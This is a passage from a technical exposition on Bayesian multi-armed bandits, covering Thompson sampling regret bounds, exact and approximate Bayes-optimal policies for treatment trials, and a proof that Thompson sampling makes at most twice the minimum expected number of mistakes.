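which is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. Thompson sampling never computes the confidence bounds. They appear only in the proof, so the best possible choice of bounds applies automatically, whereas a UCB policy depends on the bounds that its designer picked.

Bubeck and Liu later removed the logarithm and proved a bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$. The square root is much larger than a logarithm because these bounds cover every prior, including priors concentrated on near ties. Suppose 10,000 patients each receive one of two treatments whose cure rates differ by one percentage point. The difference is barely detectable with this many patients, and giving everyone the worse treatment loses 100 cures, which is $\sqrt{10{,}000}$. Under some priors of this sort, even the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Uniform priors are more favourable because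 under them the probability that the cure rates differ by less than one percentage point is only 2%.

### The information ratio

The bound above does not improve if the doctor starts out almost certain which arm is best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derived one that does. They measure the initial uncertainty by the entropy of the best arm, $H(A^*) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, where $p_a$ is the prior probability that arm $a$ is best. The information gain $I_t$ is the amount by which the result of round $t$ is expected to lower this entropy. The information ratio is

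$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t}]\big)^2}{I_t},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expectation given the history. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best arm. If the ratio is low, a policy can have high regret in a round only when it also learns a lot.

In the symmetric two-coin problem of Hirling and colleagues, the better coin wins with probability 0.7 and the worse one with probability 0.3. At even odds, Thompson sampling picks the wrong coin half the time, for an expected regret of 0.2. One toss moves the odds to 70:30 in one direction or the other, which lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.611. The information ratio is $0.2^2/0.082 \approx 0.49$.

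If the ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the regret in each round is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma I_t}$. The total information gained cannot exceed the initial entropy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

A bound of this form holds for any policy if $\bar\Gamma$ is replaced by that policy's average information ratio, and information-directed sampling chooses arms to keep that ratio low. For Thompson sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most $K/2$. With ten arms that are equally likely to be best, the entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If one arm has a 90% chance of being best and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.54 and the regret bound falls by about half.

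The bound is also lower when the arms are related. If the mean rewards are linear functions of $d$ unknown parameters, the ratio is at most $d/2$, however many arms there are. With 120 arms and 11 parameters, the bound falls from 60 to 5.5.

### Regret and the distance from the optimum

Regret measures a policy against someone who already knows the best arm, a standard no learner can match. In the earlier two-patient example, with one treatment known to cure 55% of patients, Thompson sampling had a Bayesian regret of 0.229 cures and the Bayes-optimal policy had 0.194, so only 0.035 cures of Thompson sampling's regret were avoidable.

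A regret bound limits Thompson sampling's total regret without showing how much of it the optimal policy would also incur. For 100 patients and two treatments with uniform priors, the information-theoretic bound limits Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret to $\sqrt{100 \ln 2} \approx 8.3$ cures. By Berry's calculation, the optimal policy has a regret of about 1.8 cures. Thompson sampling therefore cures at most about 6.6 fewer patients on average than the optimal policy, but the bound does not determine whether the difference is near 6.6 or near zero.

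Attaining the Lai–Robbins bound is even weaker evidence that a policy is close to the optimum at a given horizon. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin for each of the first 1,000 patients and only then starts an asymptotically optimal policy. If the two treatments cure 90% and 70% of patients, the coin tosses lose 100 cures, more than five times the 18 that the Lai–Robbins rate gives for a million patients. The combined policy still attains the bound, because a fixed loss becomes negligible relative to $\ln T$ as $T$ grows. Lai's 1987 result compares policies with the Bayes-optimal one, but only in the limit of long horizons.

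### How often Thompson sampling pulls inferior arms

The bounds so far concern averages over many possible runs. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, studied the number of mistakes in a typical run, for rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a normal prior. In a long run, the number of pulls of an inferior arm is almost certain to be close to

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2} .$$

For normally distributed rewards, this is also the Lai–Robbins minimum for the average number of pulls. With a gap of half a standard deviation, it is about 110 pulls in a million rounds.

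The formula reflects how quickly the random draws narrow. After $n$ pulls, the draws for an inferior arm have a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Thompson sampling pulls the arm again only if its draw overcomes the gap $\Delta$, and the probability of this falls to about $1/T$ when $n$ is near the number in the formula. After that, the expected number of further pulls in $T$ rounds is small.

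Replacing the normal draws with draws from another distribution can make the typical run differ from the average. Han shows that suitable distributions make the typical number of mistakes grow as slowly as one likes. The average can be far larger because of rare runs with very high regret, so a policy may do very well in most simulations and still perform poorly on average.

If two arms tie for best, the share of pulls each receives stays random no matter how long the run is. One trial of two equally good treatments might give the first to 80% of patients, while another trial might give it to only 40%. The split has no effect on regret, but its randomness invalidates the usual confidence intervals for the two cure rates.

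Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, correct this by either widening the distribution of the draws or adding a bonus to every arm's average. Tied arms then receive nearly equal shares of the pulls in a long run, and the usual confidence intervals become valid. But the policy makes more mistakes, by a factor that must grow without limit as the horizon increases, though it can grow as slowly as $\log\log\log T$.

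## Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly and approximately

One can measure how close a rule comes to the Bayes-optimal policy by computing that policy for a fixed number of patients and comparing the two. The amount of computation required for backward induction depends mainly on how many beliefs the doctor might reach.

### Counting the states

With $K$ treatments and independent Beta priors, the state before each decision consists of $2K$ counts, namely the successes and failures on each treatment. In a trial of $T$ patients, the doctor has seen at most $T-1$ results when making any decision, so the counts add up to at most $T-1$. The number of states is therefore

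$$\binom{T+2K-1}{2K}.$$

A doctor who kept the full history would have far more cases to consider. With two treatments, each patient adds one of four possible entries to the record (either treatment, with a success or a failure), so there are $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ patients.

| Treatments | Patients | Decision states | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 715 | 349,525 |
| 2 | 100 | 4,421,275 | 5.4 × 10⁵⁹ |
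| 2 | 1,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁶⁰¹ |
| 5 | 100 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁹⁹ |

In long trials, doubling the number of patients multiplies the number of states by about 16 with two treatments and about 1,000 with five. Going from two treatments to five in a trial of 100 patients multiplies the number of states by almost ten million.

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable with many arms, but with two arms the number of belief states grows only as the fourth power of the horizon. Murphy notes that this number grows like $h^{2n}$ for $n$ arms and $h$ rounds, and calls the exact solution intractable. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that the computation "appears hopelessly intractable" even in fairly benign cases.

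### Exact solutions for two treatments

*BinaryBandit* (Jacko, 2019) describes a program that solves much larger two-armed problems than most researchers had thought possible. Much of the improvement comes from storing less. The table shows the memory needed to store the state values at 64 bits each.

| What the program stores | 99 patients | 999 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of the four counts and the round number | 74.5 GB | 7.1 million GB |
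| Every combination of the four counts | 762 MB | 7,300 GB |
| Only combinations that can occur | 33.7 MB | 312 GB |
| Only one round at a time | 1.3 MB | 1.2 GB |

The counts determine the round number, and most combinations of four counts can't occur because they add up to more than the number of patients. The Bellman equation for one round uses only the values for the next round, so the program can overwrite older values as it works backwards. Storing each value in 32 bits halves the memory again and leaves at least four significant digits.

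On an ordinary computer with 32 GB of memory, the calculation took 0.056 seconds for 120 patients and 0.91 seconds for 240. Doubling the number of patients therefore multiplied the time by about 16, as expected from the growth in the number of states. The calculation took a few minutes for about 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. The largest trial had 4,440 patients and about 1.6 × 10¹³ decision states.

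Most earlier published solutions covered about 100 patients, a number Berry had already reached in 1978. One exception, a 1991 calculation on a parallel computer, covered 320. As late as 2017, Jacko and three co-authors wrote that trials of up to 3,500 patients would be feasible on the world's most powerful supercomputer.

Overwriting old values leaves only the value of the whole trial and the best treatment for the first patient. To keep the complete policy, the program must also store a decision for every state, which limited it to 1,440 patients. The alternative is to repeat the calculation before each patient, starting from the current belief. This may be practical in a clinical trial, where patients can arrive days apart, but not on a busy website.

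With a fixed number of patients, switching to an index only reduces the numbers to keep track of from four to three, because the index of a treatment depends on its successes, its failures and the number of patients left. Jacko's survey recommends index rules over exact computation only when there are about 1,000 patients or more.

These methods soon become impractical as the number of treatments grows. With five treatments and 100 patients, storing the values for a single round takes about 17,000 GB at 32 bits per value. If all five treatments have the same prior, exchanging their labels does not change the value of a state, so we can store one state from each set of equivalent states, which reduces the number by a factor of nearly 120. Gluss used this symmetry for two treatments in 1962. But with ten treatments there are 2.5 × 10²² states, and removing duplicates still leaves at least 7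 × 10¹⁵.

### Simpler rules against the optimum

Jacko used the same backward method to evaluate simpler rules exactly, without simulation. The table gives each rule's regret, measured in cures, for a trial of 1,200 patients at four pairs of true cure rates. The optimal policy uses uniform priors.

| Rule | 90% and 70% | 70% and 50% | 50% and 30% | 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
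| Greedy | 74.3 | 54.4 | 36.2 | 7.0 |
| UCB with the UCB1 bonus | 28.5 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| UCB with a smaller bonus | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| One-step lookahead | 37.9 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| Fewest failures, then greedy | 3.7 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Bayes-optimal | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is best in three of the four columns. One-step lookahead does better at 30% and 10%, which is possible because the Bayes-optimal policy is guaranteed to be best only on average over the prior. At 90% and 70%, the Bayes-optimal policy loses about the same number of cures with 240 patients as with 1,200, so the logarithmic growth in the Lai–Robbins bound may not be visible in trials of this size.

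The smaller UCB bonus replaces the 2 in the UCB1 formula with 0.18, a value Jacko found by experiment. The usual regret guarantees no longer apply, because they require a value above 1, but the change reduces the losses by roughly three quarters or more.

The simple rule "fewest failures, then greedy" gives each of the first $2\sqrt T$ patients (about 69 out of 1,200) the treatment with the fewest failures so far, and gives later patients the treatment with the higher posterior mean. It cures only about one or two fewer patients than the optimal policy. Jacko based the first stage on Kelly's 1981 result that the Gittins policy becomes the fewest-failures rule as the discount factor approaches 1.

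Jacko chose the length of the opening stage from a small numerical study, and no theory explains why the rule works so well. The rule also depends on the aim being to maximise the number of cures. Dynamic programming can handle other aims with a fixed horizon, though some require extra information in the state.

### Looking one step ahead

One-step lookahead, also known as the knowledge gradient, treats the next patient as the last one from whom the doctor will learn. Everyone after that gets whichever treatment then has the highest posterior mean. With $n$ patients left, the score of treatment $a$ is

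$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b] + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \mathbb{E}[\theta_j \mid b'] \;\Big|\; b, a\Big].$$

The doctor gives the treatment with the highest score, updates the belief and calculates new scores. Each score replaces the value of the remaining trial, $V_{n-1}(b')$, with the value of giving everyone who remains the same treatment. This is exact when two patients are left. In the earlier three-patient example, where the old treatment cures 55% of patients and the new one has a uniform prior, the new treatment scores 1.717. Its true value is 1.725, and both figures lead to the same choice.

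One-step lookahead fails when a single result can't change a later decision. Suppose the old treatment cures 70% of patients. A success on the new treatment would raise its expected cure rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%, so one-step lookahead assigns no value to trying it. The doctor would never try the new treatment, even with a million patients left. The optimal policy tries it with 40 patients left, because the break-even rate is then 81.1%, which is above the old treatment's 70%.

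This helps explain why the method's losses in Jacko's table vary so much. Suppose the better treatment fails on its first patient, so that the doctor's belief about its success rate is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3. One success would raise the mean only to 1/2. If the other treatment cures 70% of patients, its mean will probably stay above 1/2, and the doctor will not return to the better one. If the other treatment cures only 10%, its mean soon falls below 1/3 and the doctor switches back.

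Looking further ahead can avoid this error, but the number of possible states grows with every step. Tree search saves work by sampling only some of the possible futures. Cserna and colleagues instead list all the states that can arise over the next few pulls, merge those that differ only in the order of results, and estimate the value of the final states with a function built from a rule such as UCB. Their method did not improve on existing rules for ordinary success-or-failure bandits, but they report large improvements when the prior relates the arms, as when a shop knows that a 10% discount will attract more customers than a 5% discount.

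### Solving an easier problem first

Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, consider problems with many arms, such as choosing which of thousands of pages a website should show. They first relax the limit of $T$ pulls so that it only has to hold on average over all possible results, rather than for every result. A doctor with 100 patients could then plan to treat 150 in some cases and 50 in others.

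The relaxation lets one plan for each arm separately. One subtracts a penalty from the reward for each pull and finds the best rule for when to stop pulling, using only that arm's belief. If the rules for all the arms together use more than $T$ pulls on average, the penalty must rise. With five treatments and 100 patients, this involves 5 × 5,050 = 25,250 states instead of 4.3 × 10¹³. The optimal value of the relaxed problem is at least as high as that of the original, since every policy allowed in the original also meets the weaker limit.

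The single-arm plans may not fit into $T$ rounds, so Guha and Munagala arrange them in a sequence that does. In each plan, all pulls of the arm are consecutive, whereas an optimal policy might leave gaps between them. They can make the pulls consecutive because the expected value of the next belief is the current belief. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, they prove that the resulting policy earns at least $1/(2+\varepsilon)$ of the optimal reward, even though it never returns to an arm it has left. An earlier analysis by Farias and Madan guaranteed one eighth of the optimal reward.

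A guarantee of about half the optimum is of little use in a small trial. With two treatments, uniform priors and 100 patients, it guarantees only about 32 expected cures, fewer than the 50 expected from choosing treatments without using the results.

The guarantee is more useful when good arms are rare. Suppose a website has 1,000 pages and 1,000 visitors, and each page has a 1% chance of being liked by every visitor and is otherwise liked by none. Showing a new page until one succeeds, and then keeping it, satisfies about 900 visitors on average. A policy guaranteed to do at least half as well satisfies at least about 450, whereas choosing a page at random and keeping it satisfies only 10. Guha and Munagala also prove that a constant fraction of the optimum can be guaranteed when results are delayed or there is a penalty for switching between arms, where ordinary index policies can perform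 poorly.

### Information-directed sampling

Information-directed sampling chooses arms to keep Russo and Van Roy's information ratio low. Let $\Delta_a$ be the expected regret of pulling arm $a$ now, and let $g_a$ be the expected reduction in uncertainty about which arm is best, measured by entropy. The policy sets the probabilities $q_a$ of pulling each arm to minimise

$$\frac{\big(\sum_a q_a \Delta_a\big)^2}{\sum_a q_a g_a}.$$

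Take the earlier example in which treatment 1 cures half of patients, while treatment 2 cures everyone with probability 0.4 and otherwise nobody. A doctor who knew whether treatment 2 worked could expect to cure 0.7 of the next patient. The expected regret is therefore 0.2 for treatment 1 and 0.3 for treatment 2. Treatment 1 provides no information, but one patient on treatment 2 removes all the uncertainty, which is 0.673 in units of entropy. If $q$ is the probability of giving treatment 2, the ratio is

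$$\frac{(0.2 + 0.1q)^2}{0.673\,q},$$

which is smallest at $q = 1$. Information-directed sampling therefore always starts with treatment 2, which is optimal if at least two patients are left. Thompson sampling starts with it only 40% of the time.

However, the ratio does not depend on how many patients are left, so information-directed sampling would also give treatment 2 to the last patient. This lowers the chance of a cure from 50% to 40% to gain information that nobody will use.

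In simulations, this flaw adds little regret over a few hundred rounds. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2018) reports 20,000 trials of 200 rounds with two arms and uniform priors. Information-directed sampling had an average regret of 2.43 successes, compared with 2.24 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 3.45 for Thompson sampling. Information-directed sampling took 3.7 seconds of computing per trial, compared with 0.017 for Thompson sampling.

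### Between Thompson sampling and the optimum

Min and colleagues also devised a family of policies with Thompson sampling at one end and the Bayes-optimal policy at the other. Before each pull, a policy in this family does the following:

1. It draws a success rate for each arm from the current belief, and then draws the results of all future pulls.
2. It finds the best plan for an imaginary planner who can see those results but must pay a penalty for using them.
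3. It pulls the first arm in that plan, observes the real result and starts again.

The penalty must average zero for any policy that chooses without seeing the future. The planner, who does see it, can therefore follow the Bayes-optimal policy and earn that policy's usual average reward. The planner may also do better by using what it sees, so its best average payoff after penalties is an upper bound on the average reward of any policy that can't see the future.

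Different penalties give different policies. In Thompson sampling, the penalty removes the effect of chance in individual results, so the planner can use only the drawn success rates. The best plan is then to pull the arm with the highest drawn rate every time.

A small change takes account of the horizon. A limited number of pulls can't reveal a success rate exactly, so the planner compares the posterior means each arm would have after $n-1$ more results, where $n$ is the number of rounds left. Suppose the beliefs are Beta(3,1) for treatment 1 and Beta(1,2) for treatment 2, with two patients left. One more result would change treatment 1's mean to 4/5 or 3/5 and treatment 2's to 1/2 or 1/4. Treatment 1 has the higher mean in every case, so the policy always chooses it, which is optimal. Thompson sampling would still choose treatment 2 with probability 10%.

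More accurate penalties account for the doctor's gradual learning. In one version, the planner receives the posterior mean at the time of each pull and decides how to divide the pulls among the arms. Another also penalizes the planner for knowing in advance how the beliefs will change. The ideal penalty exactly cancels what the planner gains from seeing the future, but computing it requires the Bayes-optimal value function, which the method was meant to avoid.

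The table gives the results for two arms and 200 rounds. The index version does not strictly belong to the family, but it uses the same method to estimate each arm's break-even rate for the rounds remaining.

| Policy | Average regret | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.45 | 0.017 |
| Means after $n-1$ results | 3.17 | 0.037 |
| Best division of the pulls | 2.87 | 0.53 |
| Additional charge for future beliefs | 2.70 | 29.5 |
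| Index version | 2.29 | 3.6 |
| Bayes-optimal | 2.24 | – |

For a problem this small, the slower approximations are pointless. Jacko's program finds the complete optimal policy for 240 patients in less than a second, and each decision then requires only a lookup.

The approximations matter when there are too many arms for an exact solution. With ten arms and 500 rounds, average regret was 23.6 for Thompson sampling, 14.7 for information-directed sampling and 13.6 for the index version. Someone who knew the best arm would average 454.0 successes, but the planner's payoff in the version that divides the pulls limits any real policy to an average of about 450.2. The index version is therefore at most about 10 successes short of the optimum, and at least 3.8 of its regret is unavoidable.

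Min and colleagues also tested five arms with normally distributed rewards and very different amounts of noise. One pull was enough to learn the mean of the least noisy arm to within a standard deviation of 0.1, but the noisiest arm needed 10,000. Thompson sampling does not account for whether enough can be learned about an arm in the time left, and its average regret over 500 rounds was 122.0. Using means after $n-1$ results instead reduced this to 103.0, and a variant of the index version reduced it to 72.4.

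### Improving Thompson sampling by simulation

Instead of deriving a better rule, one can start with Thompson sampling and let a computer adjust it. Min, Moallemi and Russo (2020), in *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies*, do this by changing the distribution from which the policy draws its parameters. For normally distributed rewards, they draw an arm's mean reward in round $t$ with variance

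$$\frac{\lambda_v\,(1-t/T)^{\lambda_\gamma}}{1 + \lambda_\sigma N},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the policy has pulled the arm. With suitable values of $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_\sigma$, and with $\lambda_\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. A positive $\lambda_\gamma$ makes exploration fade out as the last round approaches.

The same adjustment would help in the earlier two-patient example, where most of Thompson sampling's shortfall came from randomising the last patient's treatment.

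To choose the settings, the computer simulates many bandit problems drawn from the prior and makes small changes that raise the average reward. This requires knowing how each setting affects the policy's choices. The probability that Thompson sampling pulls a given arm usually has no simple formula, but the density of the parameters it draws often does. Min, Moallemi and Russo therefore treat the drawn parameters $\tilde\theta_t$ as the policy's action. If $p_\lambda$ is their density given the history $H_{t-1}$, and $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$, the gradient of the expected total reward is

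$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\lambda \log p_\lambda(\tilde\theta_t \mid H_{t-1}) \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s\Big].$$

Following this gradient makes draws that led to high rewards more likely. The gradient estimates are noisy because a high reward may only mean that the simulated problem had good arms. One remedy is to run the same policy twice on each problem and use the difference between the two total rewards, which worked well in their experiments.

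They report that the tuned policies improve on Thompson sampling when the horizon is short, when some arms are much noisier than others, and even in a standard problem with a long horizon. Almost all the computation is done in advance, so the finished policy runs about as fast as Thompson sampling. This approach suits a news site that faces a similar problem every day with a new set of articles.

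The search can find only policies that the chosen settings allow, and it may stop at a local optimum that is far from the best. The settings are also specific to the simulated problems. A policy tuned for 500 rounds stops exploring near round 500, even if the site then continues for another 5,000.

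## Thompson sampling measured against the Bayes-optimal policy, 2014 to 2026

Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy both choose an arm based on the current belief and update that belief by Bayes' rule after each pull. Thompson sampling is therefore a policy in the Bayes-adaptive process, although a randomised one. The two differ in how they plan.

### Planning as if nothing were left to learn

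Suppose $n$ patients are left and the doctor draws the success rates $\theta'$ from the belief. If these rates were the true ones, giving treatment $a$ now and the best treatment to everyone afterwards would be worth

$$\theta'_a + (n-1)\max_j \theta'_j .$$

The second term is the same for every treatment, so the doctor picks the one with the highest drawn rate. In the Bellman equation, the corresponding term, $\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a]$, depends on the treatment. The plan behind each Thompson choice treats the drawn rates as known, so it includes no value for what the doctor would learn from a treatment. The doctor discards the plan after one patient and draws new rates.

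Thompson sampling also does not use the number of patients left, so it still randomises the last patient's treatment in the two-patient example. The Bayes-optimal policy for a fixed number of patients depends on how many are left and needs no randomness.

A rule that uses neither randomness nor the number of patients left can fail badly. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), by Russo and Van Roy, gives an example in which one treatment is known to cure 50% of patients and the other cures either 75% or 25%. Suppose a deterministic rule depends only on the probability that the second treatment cures 75%. If the rule chooses the known treatment at some value of that probability, the doctor stays with it forever, because its results don't change the probability. If the rule never chooses the known treatment, the doctor keeps using the other one however often it fails.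 Either way, for some starting belief, regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. Thompson sampling avoids this by trying the uncertain treatment sometimes, and less often as evidence against it builds up.

### One draw or the full expectation

*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studies how a person can steer a bandit learner by choosing the answers to its questions. A supplement describes Thompson sampling in terms of the Bayes-adaptive process. At each step, Thompson sampling estimates the transition probabilities from a single draw instead of taking the full expectation over the belief, and acts greedily on the estimate.

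This description gives the right choice of arm. In the Bayes-adaptive process, the next patient on treatment $a$ recovers with probability $\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b]$. Thompson sampling replaces that probability with a single draw $\theta'_a$ and greedily chooses the treatment with the highest drawn rate. But a reader could take the description to mean that Thompson sampling is a rough version of the Bayes-optimal policy, and that more draws would bring it closer.

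Averaging more draws brings Thompson sampling closer to the greedy policy instead. In the earlier example, treatment 1 cures half of patients, while treatment 2 has a 40% chance of curing everyone and a 60% chance of curing nobody. With one draw, the doctor gives treatment 2 with probability 40%. A doctor who averages several draws gives it only if it works in more than half of them, which happens with probability 35% for three draws, 25% for eleven and about 2% for 101. A doctor who uses the full expectation estimates treatment 2's success rate at 40%, below treatment 1's 50%, and never tries it.

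Over 100 patients, the greedy policy cures 50 on average, Thompson sampling 69.4 and the Bayes-optimal policy 69.7. Thompson sampling does better than the greedy policy because it acts on a single random draw from the posterior instead of the posterior mean. The error in the draw sometimes makes treatment 2 look better than treatment 1, and one trial of treatment 2 is enough to show whether it is.

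What the greedy policy lacks is lookahead over beliefs that change with the results. The estimate and the lookahead are separate choices:

| Estimate of the success rates | Greedy choice | Lookahead to the last patient |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, treated as known | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling |
| Full expectation, updated after each result | Greedy policy | Bayes-optimal policy |

Lookahead makes no difference in the first row because there is nothing to learn about rates that the plan treats as known.

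### An arm that is never best but names the best one

Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is best, so it never pulls an arm that is certainly not the best. This is harmless if such an arm provides information only about itself, but the loss can be large if it provides information about other arms.

Suppose one of 101 arms gives a reward of 1 on every pull, the others give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Another arm gives no reward but reveals which arm is good. For a long horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the revealing arm first and the good arm from then on, so it makes one mistake. Thompson sampling tries the 101 arms in random order until one gives a reward. Its number of mistakes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50.

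If the naming arm were removed, no policy could do better than these 50 mistakes, because the only way to find the good arm would be to try the arms one by one. The naming arm lets the optimal policy make just one mistake however many arms there are, while Thompson sampling's average number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of arms.

The example is adapted from one by Russo and Van Roy, in which the revealing arm pays $1/(2\theta)$ if arm $\theta$ is the good one. This payoff identifies the good arm but is at most half of what that arm pays. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* notes that UCB policies never pull the revealing arm either, because some other arm always has a higher upper confidence bound. Information-directed sampling does pull it.

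Another example from the same work shows that Thompson sampling passes up information even when, unlike with the revealing arm, gathering it would not lower the expected immediate payoff. An advertiser has one unit to spend per round and 128 possible audiences, of which exactly one responds. The payoff is the share of the budget spent on that audience. Spending everything on one audience pays 1 with probability 1/128. Splitting the budget equally among 64 pays 1/64 with probability 1/2, which is the same on average but also rules out half of the audiences. By halving the list each round, the advertiser finds the right audience within seven rounds. Thompson sampling never splits the budget, because splitting would not be best if the audience were known. It tries audiences one at a time and spends an average of 63.5 rounds on wrong ones before it finds the right one.

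### Counting mistakes

In these examples, one action provides information about several others. For independent arms, Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, conjectured that the expected number of mistakes Thompson sampling makes, averaged over the prior, is at most twice that of the policy that makes the fewest. They proved this for two arms, and for problems in which each arm's value is either high or low and a single pull reveals it.

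No smaller factor is possible, even with one round and two arms. Let $q$ be the probability that arm 1 is best. Thompson sampling makes a mistake if it pulls arm 1 when arm 2 is best, or the reverse, which has probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Suppose the first of two arms is better with probability $q$. Thompson sampling picks the worse arm with probability $2q(1-q)$, while always pulling the arm more likely to be better does so with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$. These probabilities are 0.18 and 0.10 at $q = 0.9$, and 0.0198 and 0.01 at $q = 0.99$. Their ratio is $2\max(q, 1-q)$, which approaches 2 as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

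The factor can also be close to 2 over many rounds. With the all-or-nothing treatment 2 and at least two patients, the doctor minimizes expected mistakes by trying it first. This is a mistake with probability 0.6, and the doctor makes none afterwards. In a long trial, a doctor using Thompson sampling makes the same mistake if treatment 2 doesn't work. If it does work, the doctor gives treatment 1 to an average of 1.5 patients before trying it. The expected total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 mistakes, twice the minimum of 0.6.

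The general conjecture stayed open for twelve years. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, July 2026) gave a proof found by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The proof holds for any finite or countably infinite number of arms and any number of rounds, provided the arms are independent under the prior and each can change only when pulled.

The theorem compares Thompson sampling with every other policy, so Thompson sampling also makes at most twice as many mistakes as the policy that maximises expected reward. The theorem still holds if the best arm is the one with the highest value of some other hidden score, such as the variability of its results, instead of the highest mean reward, as long as Thompson sampling draws the scores from the belief and pulls the arm with the highest one.

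Because Thompson sampling does not depend on the number of rounds left, the same policy is within a factor of 2 of optimal at every horizon. Sellke and Valiant use this to extend the result to geometric discounting. Discounting is equivalent to stopping at a random time, and because the bound holds for each stopping time, it also holds for their average. The same argument works for any weights on the rounds that never increase over time.

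### What one Thompson choice can cost

The proof bounds the harm from letting Thompson sampling make a single choice. Let $q_i$ be the probability that arm $i$ is best. Thompson sampling pulls arm $i$ with probability $q_i$ and is then right with probability $q_i$, so its chance of a mistake is $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. Let $L_{n+1}$ be the fewest expected mistakes possible in $n+1$ rounds. Let $H_i$ be the fewest possible in $n$ rounds for someone who first gets one free result from arm $i$. The central inequality is

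$$L_{n+1} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(1 - \sum_i q_i^2\Big) + \sum_i q_i H_i .$$

If a doctor uses Thompson sampling for one patient and then makes as few mistakes as possible, the expected total number of mistakes is $1 - \sum_i q_i^2 + \sum_i q_i H_i$. By the inequality, this exceeds the minimum by at most half of Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake on that one patient. Summed over the whole trial, the excess is at most half of Thompson sampling's expected mistakes, so its expected total is at most twice the minimum. Sellke and Valiant present the same step as an induction on the number of rounds.

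With the all-or-nothing treatment and two patients, Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake on the first patient is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The doctor learns nothing from treatment 1, which leaves 0.4 expected mistakes on the second patient, but learns enough from treatment 2 to avoid a mistake. Thompson sampling chooses treatment 1 with probability 0.6, so using it for the first patient and then making the best possible choice for the second gives 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72 expected mistakes. The minimum is 0.6, so the Thompson choice adds 0.12, which is within the limit of 0.24.

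### The swapping argument

To prove the inequality, we compare a doctor who follows any plan for $n+1$ rounds with a second doctor who has only $n$ rounds but gets a free result from arm $i$. The second doctor can copy the plan, using the free result in place of the first pull of arm $i$. If the plan never calls for arm $i$, the second doctor skips the last pull. Either way, the second doctor makes all but one of the first doctor's pulls.

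If Thompson sampling chooses the arm $i$ that gives the free result, the second doctor avoids one mistake whenever the omitted pull would have been a mistake. The inequality follows if this happens at least half as often as Thompson sampling would make a mistake.

Thompson sampling picks the best arm in an imagined world drawn from the same belief as the real one, so it makes a mistake when the two worlds have different best arms. By symmetry, the imagined world's best arm is better than the real world's in half of these cases. It is therefore enough to match each such case with its own equally likely case in which the omitted pull is a mistake.

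Often the omitted pull is already a mistake, and the case can be matched with itself. Cases where the omitted pull is not a mistake are difficult. The table shows one, with three arms and a plan that pulls only arms 1 and 2, ending with arm 1.

| Arm | Does the plan pull it? | Real mean | Imagined mean | Real mean after swap | Imagined mean after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
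| 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Before the swap, Thompson sampling picks arm 3, which has the highest sampled mean. The plan never pulls arm 3, so the second doctor leaves out the last pull. That pull was not a mistake, because it was of arm 1, which is actually the best arm.

Suppose we swap the real and imagined versions of every arm that the plan never pulls. The new pair of worlds is just as likely as the old one, because both versions come from the same belief and the arms are independent. The plan also proceeds exactly as before, because none of the results it uses have changed. But the real best arm is now arm 3, which the plan never pulls. The second doctor can omit only a pull that the plan makes, so the omitted pull is a mistake.

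The same reasoning covers every difficult case. The plan never pulls Thompson sampling's arm, because if it did, the omitted pull would be of that arm and would be a mistake. The swap therefore always moves that arm into the real world, where it is the best arm. After the swap, the real world has the better best arm, and a second swap restores the original pair, so no case is used twice.

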